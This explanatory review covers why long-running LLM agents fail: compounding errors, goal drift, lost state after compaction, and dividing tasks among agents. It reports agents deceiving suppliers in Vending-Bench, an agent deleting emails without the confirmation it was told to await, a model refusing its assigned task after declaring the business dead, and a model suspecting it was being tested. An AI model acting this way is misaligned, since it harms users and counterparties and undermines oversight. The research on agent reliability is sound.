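*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) had already reported something like self-conditioning. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were asked questions that they often answered wrongly and then justified with a further false claim. When these claims were presented separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could therefore reject most of the false claims, but had made them anyway to fit the answers they had already given.

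*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error led the models to make some of the missing corrections. The paper links this failure to training text that contains few examples of writers correcting themselves.

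In long factual answers, one unsupported claim also makes the next more likely. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that an unsupported claim multiplied the risk of another by 1.08 for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 1.71 for one with 8 billion. This could happen because some subjects are harder than others, but the pattern held in answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. Difficult facts may still be close together within an answer, which could also explain the pattern.

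The underlying rates don't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. After a supported claim, the small model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time and the large one's 29%. Multiplying these rates by the two models' factors gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the large model was less likely to make an unsupported claim in both cases. The small model's factor also couldn't exceed about 1.35, because a risk of 74% can't rise above 100%.

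### Conversations that take a wrong turn

Models also have trouble when a user reveals a request bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated such conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they received the same information in one message. They lost some ability, but the larger loss was in reliability. When a model made a mistake, it usually did not recover. For example, an agent that has recommended a $40 USB stick may keep defending it after the user mentions the $15 limit.

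This looks like self-conditioning, but the study can't isolate that effect because the information also arrives in a different order. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, and report that their method for resolving it reduced the loss considerably. Both explanations may be partly right, since a model may first misjudge an incomplete request and then build on its own premature answer.

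Training can reduce this weakness. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a copy of the model that saw the whole request to teach a copy that received it in pieces. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their single-message performance.

### Does it happen in real agents?

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on the running total is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Each turn has one right answer, whereas an agent chooses among many actions, and more than one plan may be correct. They therefore read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for runs in which earlier mistakes seemed to lead to later ones. They found this in roughly 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (questions that require research and tools). These judgments are subjective,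 and a model will make repeated mistakes on a task that is too hard for it, even if the earlier ones don't cause the later ones.

The same problem weakens much of the other evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a coding agent based on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time, so the lower rate may reflect their difficulty rather than any effect of the failure. Wang and colleagues give more weight to a study that ran the same model on the same task repeatedly. In that study, a tool call that departed from the usual sequence raised the chance of another departure at the next call by 22.7 percentage points.

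Agents may also repeat mistakes because they copy what is in their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Changing the wording of the error message made almost no difference, but replacing the text of the failed call with a description of the failure removed nearly all the repetition.

But a record of failure can also discourage repetition. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), recording a failed move made the model more likely to choose it if the model would never have chosen it otherwise. When the error was one the model was likely to make on its own, keeping the exact record led to fewer repetitions than deleting it. Experiments that insert artificial mistakes, such as those by Sinha and colleagues, may therefore be a poor guide to how models react to their own. Copying also can't fully explain the running-total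 result, because a model that only repeated an old total would seldom produce the next wrong one.

A wrong number can persist without making the model more error-prone. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a series of records with its thinking mode off. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. It still added 1 each time, so these steps count as correct under the definition of step accuracy. When each message included a reminder of the true number, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

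### Recovery and the danger of a clean record

Agents often recover from their mistakes without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in the records of agents that operated computers and websites. The agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in the computer tasks, in a median of two steps, and from 32.8% in the web tasks, in a median of three. In the computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%.

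After an agent had recovered from one error, it also recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type. Past mistakes can therefore be useful to an agent if the record also shows how it fixed them. The figure may be high partly because the types of error an agent has already fixed once are likely to be easier than average. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

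Thinking seems to help models recover from failures on some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary chat models on problems where step-by-step work helps. On LogiQA2, a logic test that depends more on recognising patterns, the chat models recovered more often.

If old mistakes cause new ones, one remedy is to remove them from the history. This is safe in the running-total task, where the mistake exists only in the text, but an agent's mistake may also have changed a file, a database or an order. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy in that situation in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning task, edited the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They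 then measured what share of the next few entries ended up correct.

| History given to the model | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| With an added note that contained no information | 51% |
| With an added note that identified the mistake and gave the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The rewritten history contained the right value, but it also implied that nothing remained to be fixed. The helpful note worked largely because it supplied the answer. In a further test, a note that only pointed out the mistake had no clear effect. The models that continued the work were reading another model's mistakes, so the results concern errors in an agent's record generally, not just a model's own.

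Pakhomov and colleagues found a similar pattern in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. When a change to a database had not taken effect, task success was 45% after an accurate error message and 28% after a false confirmation. When the change had taken effect, a false error message lowered success from 49% to 38%. If the change had added a new entry, Claude Sonnet 5 responded to the false error by adding the entry again in about half of its runs.

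## Losing sight of the goal and of what has been done

Many long runs stop serving the user even though the text is fluent and each step looks reasonable. This happens because the agent takes up another aim (goal drift) or loses information about what it has already done (state loss). For example, a false error message can lead an agent to add the same database entry twice, with each step making sense given what the agent has read.

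### How to tell drift from lost facts

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the state of a task into four kinds of facts: the requirements to satisfy, the actions completed, the files or other things produced, and what the agent has found out about its environment.

Goal drift and state loss can look identical in a transcript. Suppose the agent that went to buy a USB stick has placed the order and then writes:

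> Before I finish, I will compare the warranties on three more sticks.

The agent may have lost the fact that it has already bought a stick, or comparing sticks may have become its aim. The second problem is drift, in which the agent would still act against the goal if it had all the facts it once had. A researcher can tell the two apart by putting the order confirmation back into the context window and running the step again several times. If the agent now reports the purchase and stops, the problem was state loss. If it reads the confirmation and carries on with the warranties, it has drifted.

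Sometimes the agent misreads something early on and so never has the right fact. Restoring the record doesn't help then, because nothing is missing from it. Several of the worst documented breakdowns began with such a misreading.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in their *Technical Report* on goal drift, gave a model the role of portfolio manager at a fictional firm and instructed it either to maximise profit or to minimise the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Each step represented a quarter, in which the model received new prices and bought or sold stocks. Every stock was either profitable or low in emissions, never both, so the purchases showed which goal the model was pursuing.

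The simulation then put pressure on the agent to pursue the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read that competitors were earning more, or receive emails in which stakeholders argued for profit. It also got distracting technical questions and, once it had strayed, news articles that praised its new strategy. It never received a direct instruction to change its goal.

To measure drift, the researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If φ is the share of the available money that went into stocks serving the assigned goal, then

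drift = φ(without pressure) − φ(with pressure),

with negative values counted as zero. An agent that normally puts 80% of its money into the right stocks and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2.

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions also said that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal completely.

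So a few words made most of the difference, which suggests that the agents had not forgotten the goal. Emails from stakeholders are evidence about what a firm wants, and a human manager might also give them some weight. The models' training may also have contributed, since Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to have. With the simply stated profit goal, the two more capable models drifted the most, scoring above 0.9, while the two smaller ones scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

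A harder version required the agent to change course. Its lasting goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to notice when that happened, sell the profitable stocks and buy low-emission ones. Emphatic instructions were no longer enough to prevent drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters, and all four models drifted more as the phase grew longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did by far the best. Its purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell what it already owned.

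The other models also had more trouble selling the old stocks than buying the right new ones. After a long profit phase, Claude 3.5 Haiku invested almost all its new money as it should but kept much of its old portfolio. Checking only what the agent did each quarter would have missed this drift, because its mistake was failing to sell.

### Distance or imitation?

The goal's growing distance from the latest text in the context window explains little of the drift on its own. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. For nearly every model and measure, drift was much lower than after a real profit phase. However, a repeated token is probably easier to ignore than 90,000 tokens of market news.

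Another explanation is that the agent imitates its own earlier behaviour. After 32 quarters of buying profitable stocks, the context window contains 32 examples of doing so. To test this, the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced everything the agent had written with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these examples and tended to be greatest in the models that had drifted most in the original test. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence suggestive. The result is consistent with self-conditioning, except that here the agent's earlier behaviour was correct until the goal changed.

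The agents' stated goals mostly matched their behaviour. When asked for its goal at the end of runs with both pressure and a change of goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one, whereas GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. Asking an agent for its goal may therefore reveal some kinds of drift before its actions do much damage.

In the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues say they did not vary the strength of the pressure because they found no simple, objective way to measure it. The scores therefore can't show how much pressure an agent withstands. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results also left little room for improvement, and the researchers advise against using the test to compare later models.

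### Newer models, and drift that they inherit

However, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran newer models through the same simulation and found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without thinking. GPT-4o mini still drifted under the same conditions. All the models received an even more explicit version of the emphatic instructions.

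The result changed when newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after 30 quarters in which it had drifted from the goal. Each new model received the whole history and continued for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally drifted further than GPT-4o mini had. Thinking models did better, but two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often named the right goal and still failed to carry it out. Only the two GPT-5 models reliably returned to the goal.

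When other models took over from GPT-4o mini after a 32-quarter detour, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. These agents had the facts and could state the goal, so this was goal drift rather than state loss.

Models can also keep doing what they did earlier after their goal changes. In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the original instructions to say that the goal was to reduce emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking switched to reducing emissions, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The models got no notice of the edit, so they could have taken their long record of buying profitable stocks as evidence of what the user wanted.

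These results matter when one model continues another's work, because a model that never drifts when it starts from a clean window may still adopt the direction of the notes it receives. How often this happens depends on the task. Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room, where the agent had to put patients in order, and concluded that the effect of an inherited history varied greatly between the two settings.

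### Running a vending machine

The trading simulation deliberately pulls agents away from their goal. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents lose track of their goal without that pressure. A model had to run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It searched for wholesalers, ordered goods by email, set prices, and instructed a second agent that stocked the machine and collected the cash. Each of these jobs is simple, and the difficulty lay in doing them for simulated months, over runs of up to 2,000 messages that typically used about 25 million tokens.

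At every step the model could read only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To compensate, it could store unlimited information in a scratchpad and two databases. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. They scored each run by the money and unsold goods left at the end, and recorded when sales stopped and when the 30,000-token window filled.

| Model | Average final worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Days until window was full |
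|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

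One person who did the same job for five hours ended with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged far more, and in its best run it tracked stock and average daily sales and worked out that weekends were busier. But it made money in only three of its five runs, and six of the nine models had at least one run in which they sold nothing. An average over runs therefore doesn't show how likely the business is to collapse, which is what an owner would most want to know.

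### From a late delivery to the FBI

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run covered about 18 simulated days, and it went wrong over a delivery:

1. The model ordered goods and received an expected delivery date. When that morning came, it assumed that the goods had arrived and told the second agent to stock the machine. The goods were still on their way, so the attempt failed.
2. It also misread the rules. A run ended early if the model could not pay the fee for ten days in a row, but it took the limit to be ten days without sales.
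3. It searched for an emergency contact and wrote to executives who did not exist. It then sent out notices that the business was closing.
4. The simulation went on charging $2 a day. Since the model had declared the business closed, it treated the fee as theft and reported it to the FBI's internet crime centre.
5. An automatic message told it to continue its mission. It refused, on the grounds that "the business is dead" and its assets now belonged to the FBI.
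6. To further reminders it replied with an imitation entry from a crime database, then with a notice that the business was "metaphysically impossible", and finally with blank messages.

The model still had $476, by its own count, when it was writing the database entry. It could have carried on if it had waited a few hours and checked the storage again.

The trouble began when the model, which still had the delivery date, drew the wrong conclusion from it and formed a false belief about the state of the business. Each later step was consistent with that belief, until the model had lost the goal. Of the cases so far, this run by a 2024 model comes closest to Kokotajlo's forecast, because it went from a distraction to a silly direction and ended near gibberish. Even so, most of the strange messages were parodies of official documents, written in grammatical sentences.

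Other models made the same mistake about deliveries. In its worst run, o3-mini later began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and did so for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second, although the goods had arrived. Models rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did after declaring its business a failure and producing hundreds of useless messages. It noticed the date on an old email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

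Because so many runs failed over one detail, the benchmark shows less about long tasks in general. A clearer delivery notice might have prevented much of the variation between runs. But real businesses are full of such ambiguities, and the person in the trial coped with this one.

### Did the breakdowns come from a full memory?

Backlund and Petersson argue that memory limits don't explain the breakdowns. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the context window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. That figure depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose window took 111 days to fill. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.81. But the higher correlation doesn't show that full windows cause breakdowns, because both events are measured in simulated days, and a model that writes little each day will tend to reach both later.

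In seven of the nine models, sales stopped on average only after the context window had filled. The average delay was within a week for three of those models, but 51 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34 for o3-mini. The input no longer grew once the window was full, so increasing length can't explain why these two eventually stopped selling. Lost facts still could, because old messages drop out when the window is full.

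GPT-4o mini did better with a context window holding 10,000 tokens of history than with 30,000 or 60,000, though the comparison is rough because each setting had five runs and results varied widely between them. The model used its note-taking tools about equally often at every window size, so it did not compensate for a small window by writing more down.

Having notes did not ensure that a model read them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day and never read one back. The person in the trial used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summaries may still have helped the model, as a chain of thought does.

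### Vending-Bench 2 and the latest scores

The company behind the benchmark has since replaced it with a harder one. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a run lasts a full simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. The model also gets better tools for notes and reminders. Results up to the autumn of 2026, averaged over five or six runs, include:

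| Model | Final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

These amounts aren't comparable with the 2025 figures, because the rules and the length of the run have changed. The change in behaviour is clearer. In the original test, all the models used their tools much less after about 120 days, whereas the best models now tend to use theirs at a steady rate all year, according to Andon Labs. The models could still earn more, since the benchmark's makers estimate that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000. The published averages don't show how bad the worst runs are.

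The reported faults have changed as well. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. The models were instructed that only their bank balance counts, so they were still pursuing the assigned goal rather than drifting from it, but they ignored limits that a decent shopkeeper would observe.

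A low score on a long task doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost track of it. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth at running a vending machine for a year, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Throughout the year the model suspected that it was taking a test, and it recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The report doesn't establish that the model's suspicion made it trade cautiously.

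In December 2026 the company had AI agents run 15 real businesses, with $1,000 for each. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Because the trial lasted only three days, these results are better evidence of how hard it is to find customers than of how well agents stay on task.

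### Why a detail fades in a long context

A fact can be in the context window and still have no effect. A transformer's attention gives every earlier token a score for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with a small weight contributes little. If one important token scores s points higher than n other tokens that all score the same, its weight is

eˢ / (eˢ + n).

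With s = 8, the important token gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 23% among 10,000 and 3% among 100,000. Its weight stays constant only if its lead s grows by about 2.3 every time the context becomes ten times as long.

This calculation describes a difficulty real networks face but doesn't predict their performance, because they have many attention components and learn to give relevant tokens very high scores. Distractors that resemble the relevant text can do more harm than length. If an agent has read nineteen other prices that score as high as the user's $15 limit, the limit gets at most 5% of the attention weight, however short the text is.

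How well a model uses information also depends on where it appears in the context. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came at the beginning or end, and often much worse when it was in the middle. In a long agent run, the original instructions are at the beginning and the latest result is at the end, so a constraint that the user added halfway through is in the worst position.

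Models have become much better at using long inputs since then, but the problem persists in agents. Ma and colleagues describe "context rot", in which useful information gets harder to find and use as the history grows, and performance can drop sharply once the context window fills past a certain point.

A bigger window therefore doesn't guarantee a better memory. Chen and colleagues distinguish three properties that people often confuse: the number of steps in the task, the number of tokens the model can read in one pass, and whether the system as a whole keeps information from one session to the next. An agent with a small window can complete a very long task if the harness carries the right facts forward. If the harness carries nothing forward, even an agent with an enormous window starts each session without information from earlier sessions.

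### What compaction keeps and what it drops

Compaction is the usual way to carry facts forward. When the history approaches the limit of the window, the harness asks the model to summarise it. The harness then opens a fresh window containing the standing instructions, the summary and perhaps the last few messages. The rest is gone, unless the agent can search a stored copy. (The original Vending-Bench simply cut off everything older than 30,000 tokens.)

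On the shopping errand, a summary might read:

> The task is to buy a USB stick for no more than $15 including delivery. The best option so far is a 64 GB stick for $13 delivered. The next step is to place the order.

This summary keeps the goal, the current result and the next step, and nothing in it is false. But suppose the user had added halfway through that the stick must arrive by Friday, and the agent had found that one seller doesn't deliver to the user's address. Neither fact is in the summary, so the agent may now order a stick that arrives on Monday or go back to the seller it had ruled out.

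Some kinds of information are more likely to be lost than others. Standing instructions survive word for word if the harness reinserts them in each call, but a request made in passing isn't reinserted. The agent may also leave out a failed attempt or the reason for a decision, because these can look like clutter once it has moved on. Losing a prohibition is especially dangerous, because the agent has no reason to look for a rule that isn't in its context window.

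Small losses also accumulate, because each summary builds on the one before and can't restore an instruction that was dropped. If an instruction has a 98% chance of surviving each compaction (an invented figure), it has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of surviving thirty. One or two summaries in a short conversation may lose hardly anything, so the finding that one-sentence summaries often preserve the quality of a model's answers doesn't show how well they work over days.

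In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described such a loss. Yue had told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for confirmation. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent began deleting messages without asking. According to Yue, the larger inbox had triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost in the process. The agent was still pursuing its assigned goal of tidying the inbox. This is one user's diagnosis of one incident, but it fits the mechanism closely.

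### When a false note gets into the file

Memory files avoid some of these losses. The agent writes a fact to a file outside the context window, and later runs read it word for word. But a file preserves false statements too. If an agent notes "order placed" after the payment has failed, the next run has no memory of the failure and will probably wait for a parcel. That run may then add "parcel delayed", leaving two notes in the file that seem to support each other.

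Evidence against a false statement may still be present in the window where the statement was made, but in a fresh window the note is often the only evidence. Ma and colleagues see a particular danger when an agent judges its own work, because the agent can record a wrong verdict as fact, and later decisions then rest on it.

While playing the original Pokémon, a 1990s video game, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours looking for an item that the game does not contain. The item was tea, which the player needs to get past certain guards in a later remake. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 calls this "context poisoning". False statements about the game got into the model's goals and summaries, and could take a very long time to remove.

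### Claude plays Pokémon

Pokémon is a good test of state loss because the game takes tens of thousands of actions, far more than fit in a context window. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that it had connected Claude to Pokémon Red and given it screen images, functions for pressing buttons and moving around, and a basic memory. The model kept editable notes. When the history got too long, it wrote a summary and continued from there.

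Early models soon got stuck. Claude 3 Sonnet never left the house where the story begins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three of the eight gym leaders, the main opponents in the game, but on a public livestream that began the same month, it wandered for days in Mt. Moon, an early cave. An agent can go in circles in a cave because many passages look alike and the screen doesn't show which ones it has tried. Unless the notes record a dead end precisely, the agent may explore it again after the next summary, and each attempt will look sensible.

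The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake, in about 50 hours of play, which the blog considers not very far from the time a typical ten-year-old would need.

If a single mistake could have ruined the run, a model would need to get about 99.9994% of steps right to have an even chance of completing 112,000 of them. Opus 4.7 almost certainly made far more mistakes than that allows, but Pokémon lets players recover from them. A player who loses a battle returns to an earlier place but keeps the badges and most of the items. The game also stores much of the state, so an agent that has forgotten which badges it won can check a menu. An agent that handles someone's email often has nowhere to look up the instructions it has lost.

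The two results show that a chain with many summaries can reach a distant goal. They can't establish how much note-keeping improved, because one is in steps and the other in hours, the games differ, and the newer models are also better at reading the screen and planning a route.

### Which remedies have a measured effect

Stating the goal more forcefully is the easiest remedy for goal drift. In the trading simulation, it worked very well against outside pressure but was not enough when the agent had to abandon a long-established pattern. Its effect on newer models that took over a drifting run was uneven. When Menon and colleagues removed an ambiguity in the instruction by telling the agents that the whole budget included stocks they already held, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to consistent adherence, but most other models improved little or not at all.

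Repeating a fact can also restore information the chain has lost. In Serval's counting experiment, including the true number in each message brought every run back to the right count. This only works if the harness can track the correct value, which is easy for a counter or a budget and hard for something like the quality of a draft.

The largest measured gains come from a system by Ma and colleagues that changes several things at once. It keeps the state of the task in a structured record outside the context window where the work happens. The record lists requirements, outputs and facts, each marked as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. For every subtask, a model starts in a fresh context window with the original task, the record and a short description of what to do. When the model reports success, the record changes only after a separate reviewer has inspected the files or the screen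 and confirmed the result.

With Alibaba's model Qwen 3.7-Plus, this raised the number of completed tasks from 59 to 92 out of 114 on WeaveBench, a test of long computer tasks that combine several kinds of software. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 also improved, from 20.0% to 34.3% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of work in desktop applications.

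The model was the same with and without the new harness, so the gains came from the system around it. These totals don't show how much each part contributed, or how much a plain task list or progress file would help on its own. The added planning and reviewing also give the system more chances to catch a mistake. A good record can't replace skill at the task itself. Even with the harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 9 of the 108 tasks in the full OSWorld 2.0, up from 3.

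## Dividing a task among several model roles

In the harness by Ma and colleagues, separate calls to the same model plan the work, carry it out and check it. This makes the harness a bureaucracy in Kokotajlo's sense. Each call can start with a short context window that contains none of the earlier mistakes, which avoids several problems with a single stream of notes. But every hand-over can lose information that the next call needs.

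### People consulting copies of themselves

The idea is older than useful language models. In the 2010s the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". A person gets a question and a limited time to answer it, and may send smaller questions to copies of themselves, who may do the same. If everyone asks three questions and the resulting tree is ten levels deep, the lowest level alone has 59,049 people, but each person does only a short piece of work.

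HCH is a thought experiment based on factored cognition, the practical hypothesis that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small tasks for workers who each see only a little of the whole. Critics object that splitting a problem well may be the hardest part, because someone has to understand how the parts depend on one another before safely assigning them to workers who can't see the rest.

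In *AI Chains* (2021), Wu and colleagues applied a modest form of task division to language models. Users linked several prompts so that the output of one became the input of the next, and they could read or edit the text in between. A person divided the task in advance, and the model did only the resulting small tasks.

### Four ways to divide the work

Today's systems mostly combine four basic designs, each with its own kind of message between the parts:

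- A fixed pipeline calls the model in a set order. To produce a report, one call might write an outline, the next a draft based on it, and a third a shorter version of the draft. Each call may see only what the previous one produced.
- A manager splits up the task during the run. It writes instructions to subordinate agents, and each returns a report that is usually much shorter than the material it has read.
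- A reviewer receives a worker's output and the task, and returns a verdict or a list of faults for the worker to fix.
- Parallel workers share a set of files. They need not send each other any messages, since each can read what the others have saved.

Ma and colleagues combine a manager with a reviewer and restrict what each role can see and do. The manager cannot access the computer where the work happens. It reads the task record and the reviewer's reports, then writes a "contract" for one subtask, with the goal, success criteria, limits on what the worker may do and any relevant earlier evidence.

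The reviewer gets the worker's summary but not its reasoning, so it can't directly pick up a plausible but mistaken line of reasoning from the worker. The reviewer also isn't allowed to change anything. If the harness detects that the reviewer has altered the work, the reviewer's report can't count as proof that the subtask is complete.

### Buying a USB stick through a manager

In the USB errand from *What 2026 looks like*, an outer system passes the request to a "smart buyer". Suppose the user again sets a limit of $15 including delivery, and adds that the stick must fit an old laptop that has only the older, rectangular kind of USB port. The errand could then go as follows (the messages are invented):

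1. The outer system tells the smart buyer to "buy a USB stick, budget $15". The message leaves out the words about delivery and the laptop.
2. The smart buyer's manager tells a search agent to find a well-reviewed stick for under $15.
3. The search agent reads twenty product pages and recommends a 128 GB stick for $12. The page also gave a $4 delivery charge and showed the newer, oval plug, but nothing in the agent's instructions made these details worth reporting.
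4. The manager tells a purchasing agent to order that stick. The checkout page shows a total of $16. The purchasing agent's instructions name a product but no budget, so it places the order.
5. The purchasing agent reports success, and the outer system tells the user that the stick is on its way.

Every report is true, and from the second step on each agent follows its instructions, but the user still gets a stick that is too expensive and doesn't fit. A single agent could have made the same mistake, but it would have had the full request and the checkout page in one context window, which no agent had here.

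The simplest remedy is to give every agent the user's exact words along with its own instructions. Ma and colleagues do this for both the worker and the reviewer, and it takes only a few extra tokens. This preserves what the user said at the start but not what the agents discover later.

### What a team should gain and lose

Besides keeping contexts short, dividing the work lets a separate reviewer catch what a worker misses. Teams can also be faster. If a share f of the work splits evenly among n agents and the rest has to happen in order, the team works

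1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

times as fast as one agent. This formula is known as Amdahl's law. With 16 agents and f = 0.9, the team is 6.4 times as fast. With f = 0.5 it is less than twice as fast, however many more agents join.

The formula ignores the time agents spend on communication. If every agent may write to every other, 4 agents have 6 possible channels and 16 have 120. Fred Brooks made a similar point about programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), arguing that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains from extra agents levelled off or turned into losses. The explanations were redundant output, too little diversity among the agents and rising coordination costs.

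Too little diversity also weakens reviews. Suppose a worker gets 10 tasks in 100 wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of errors. If the reviewer's failures are independent of the worker's, 2 errors remain. But if the two share a blind spot that covers half of the errors, the reviewer misses all 5 of those and 1 of the other 5, so 6 remain. Shared blind spots are likely when both roles use the same model. The same problem limits voting on single steps.

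### When extra agents helped

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team had a manager, while the agents in a decentralised team debated as equals. A hybrid team had a manager, but its subordinates could also exchange some messages directly.

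All the designs had the same tools and prompts. The researchers also matched the total number of rounds, so that a team could not score higher just by working more rounds. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8% gain in finance is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's average score | Highest change reported for a team | Lowest change reported for a team |
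|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on websites) | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
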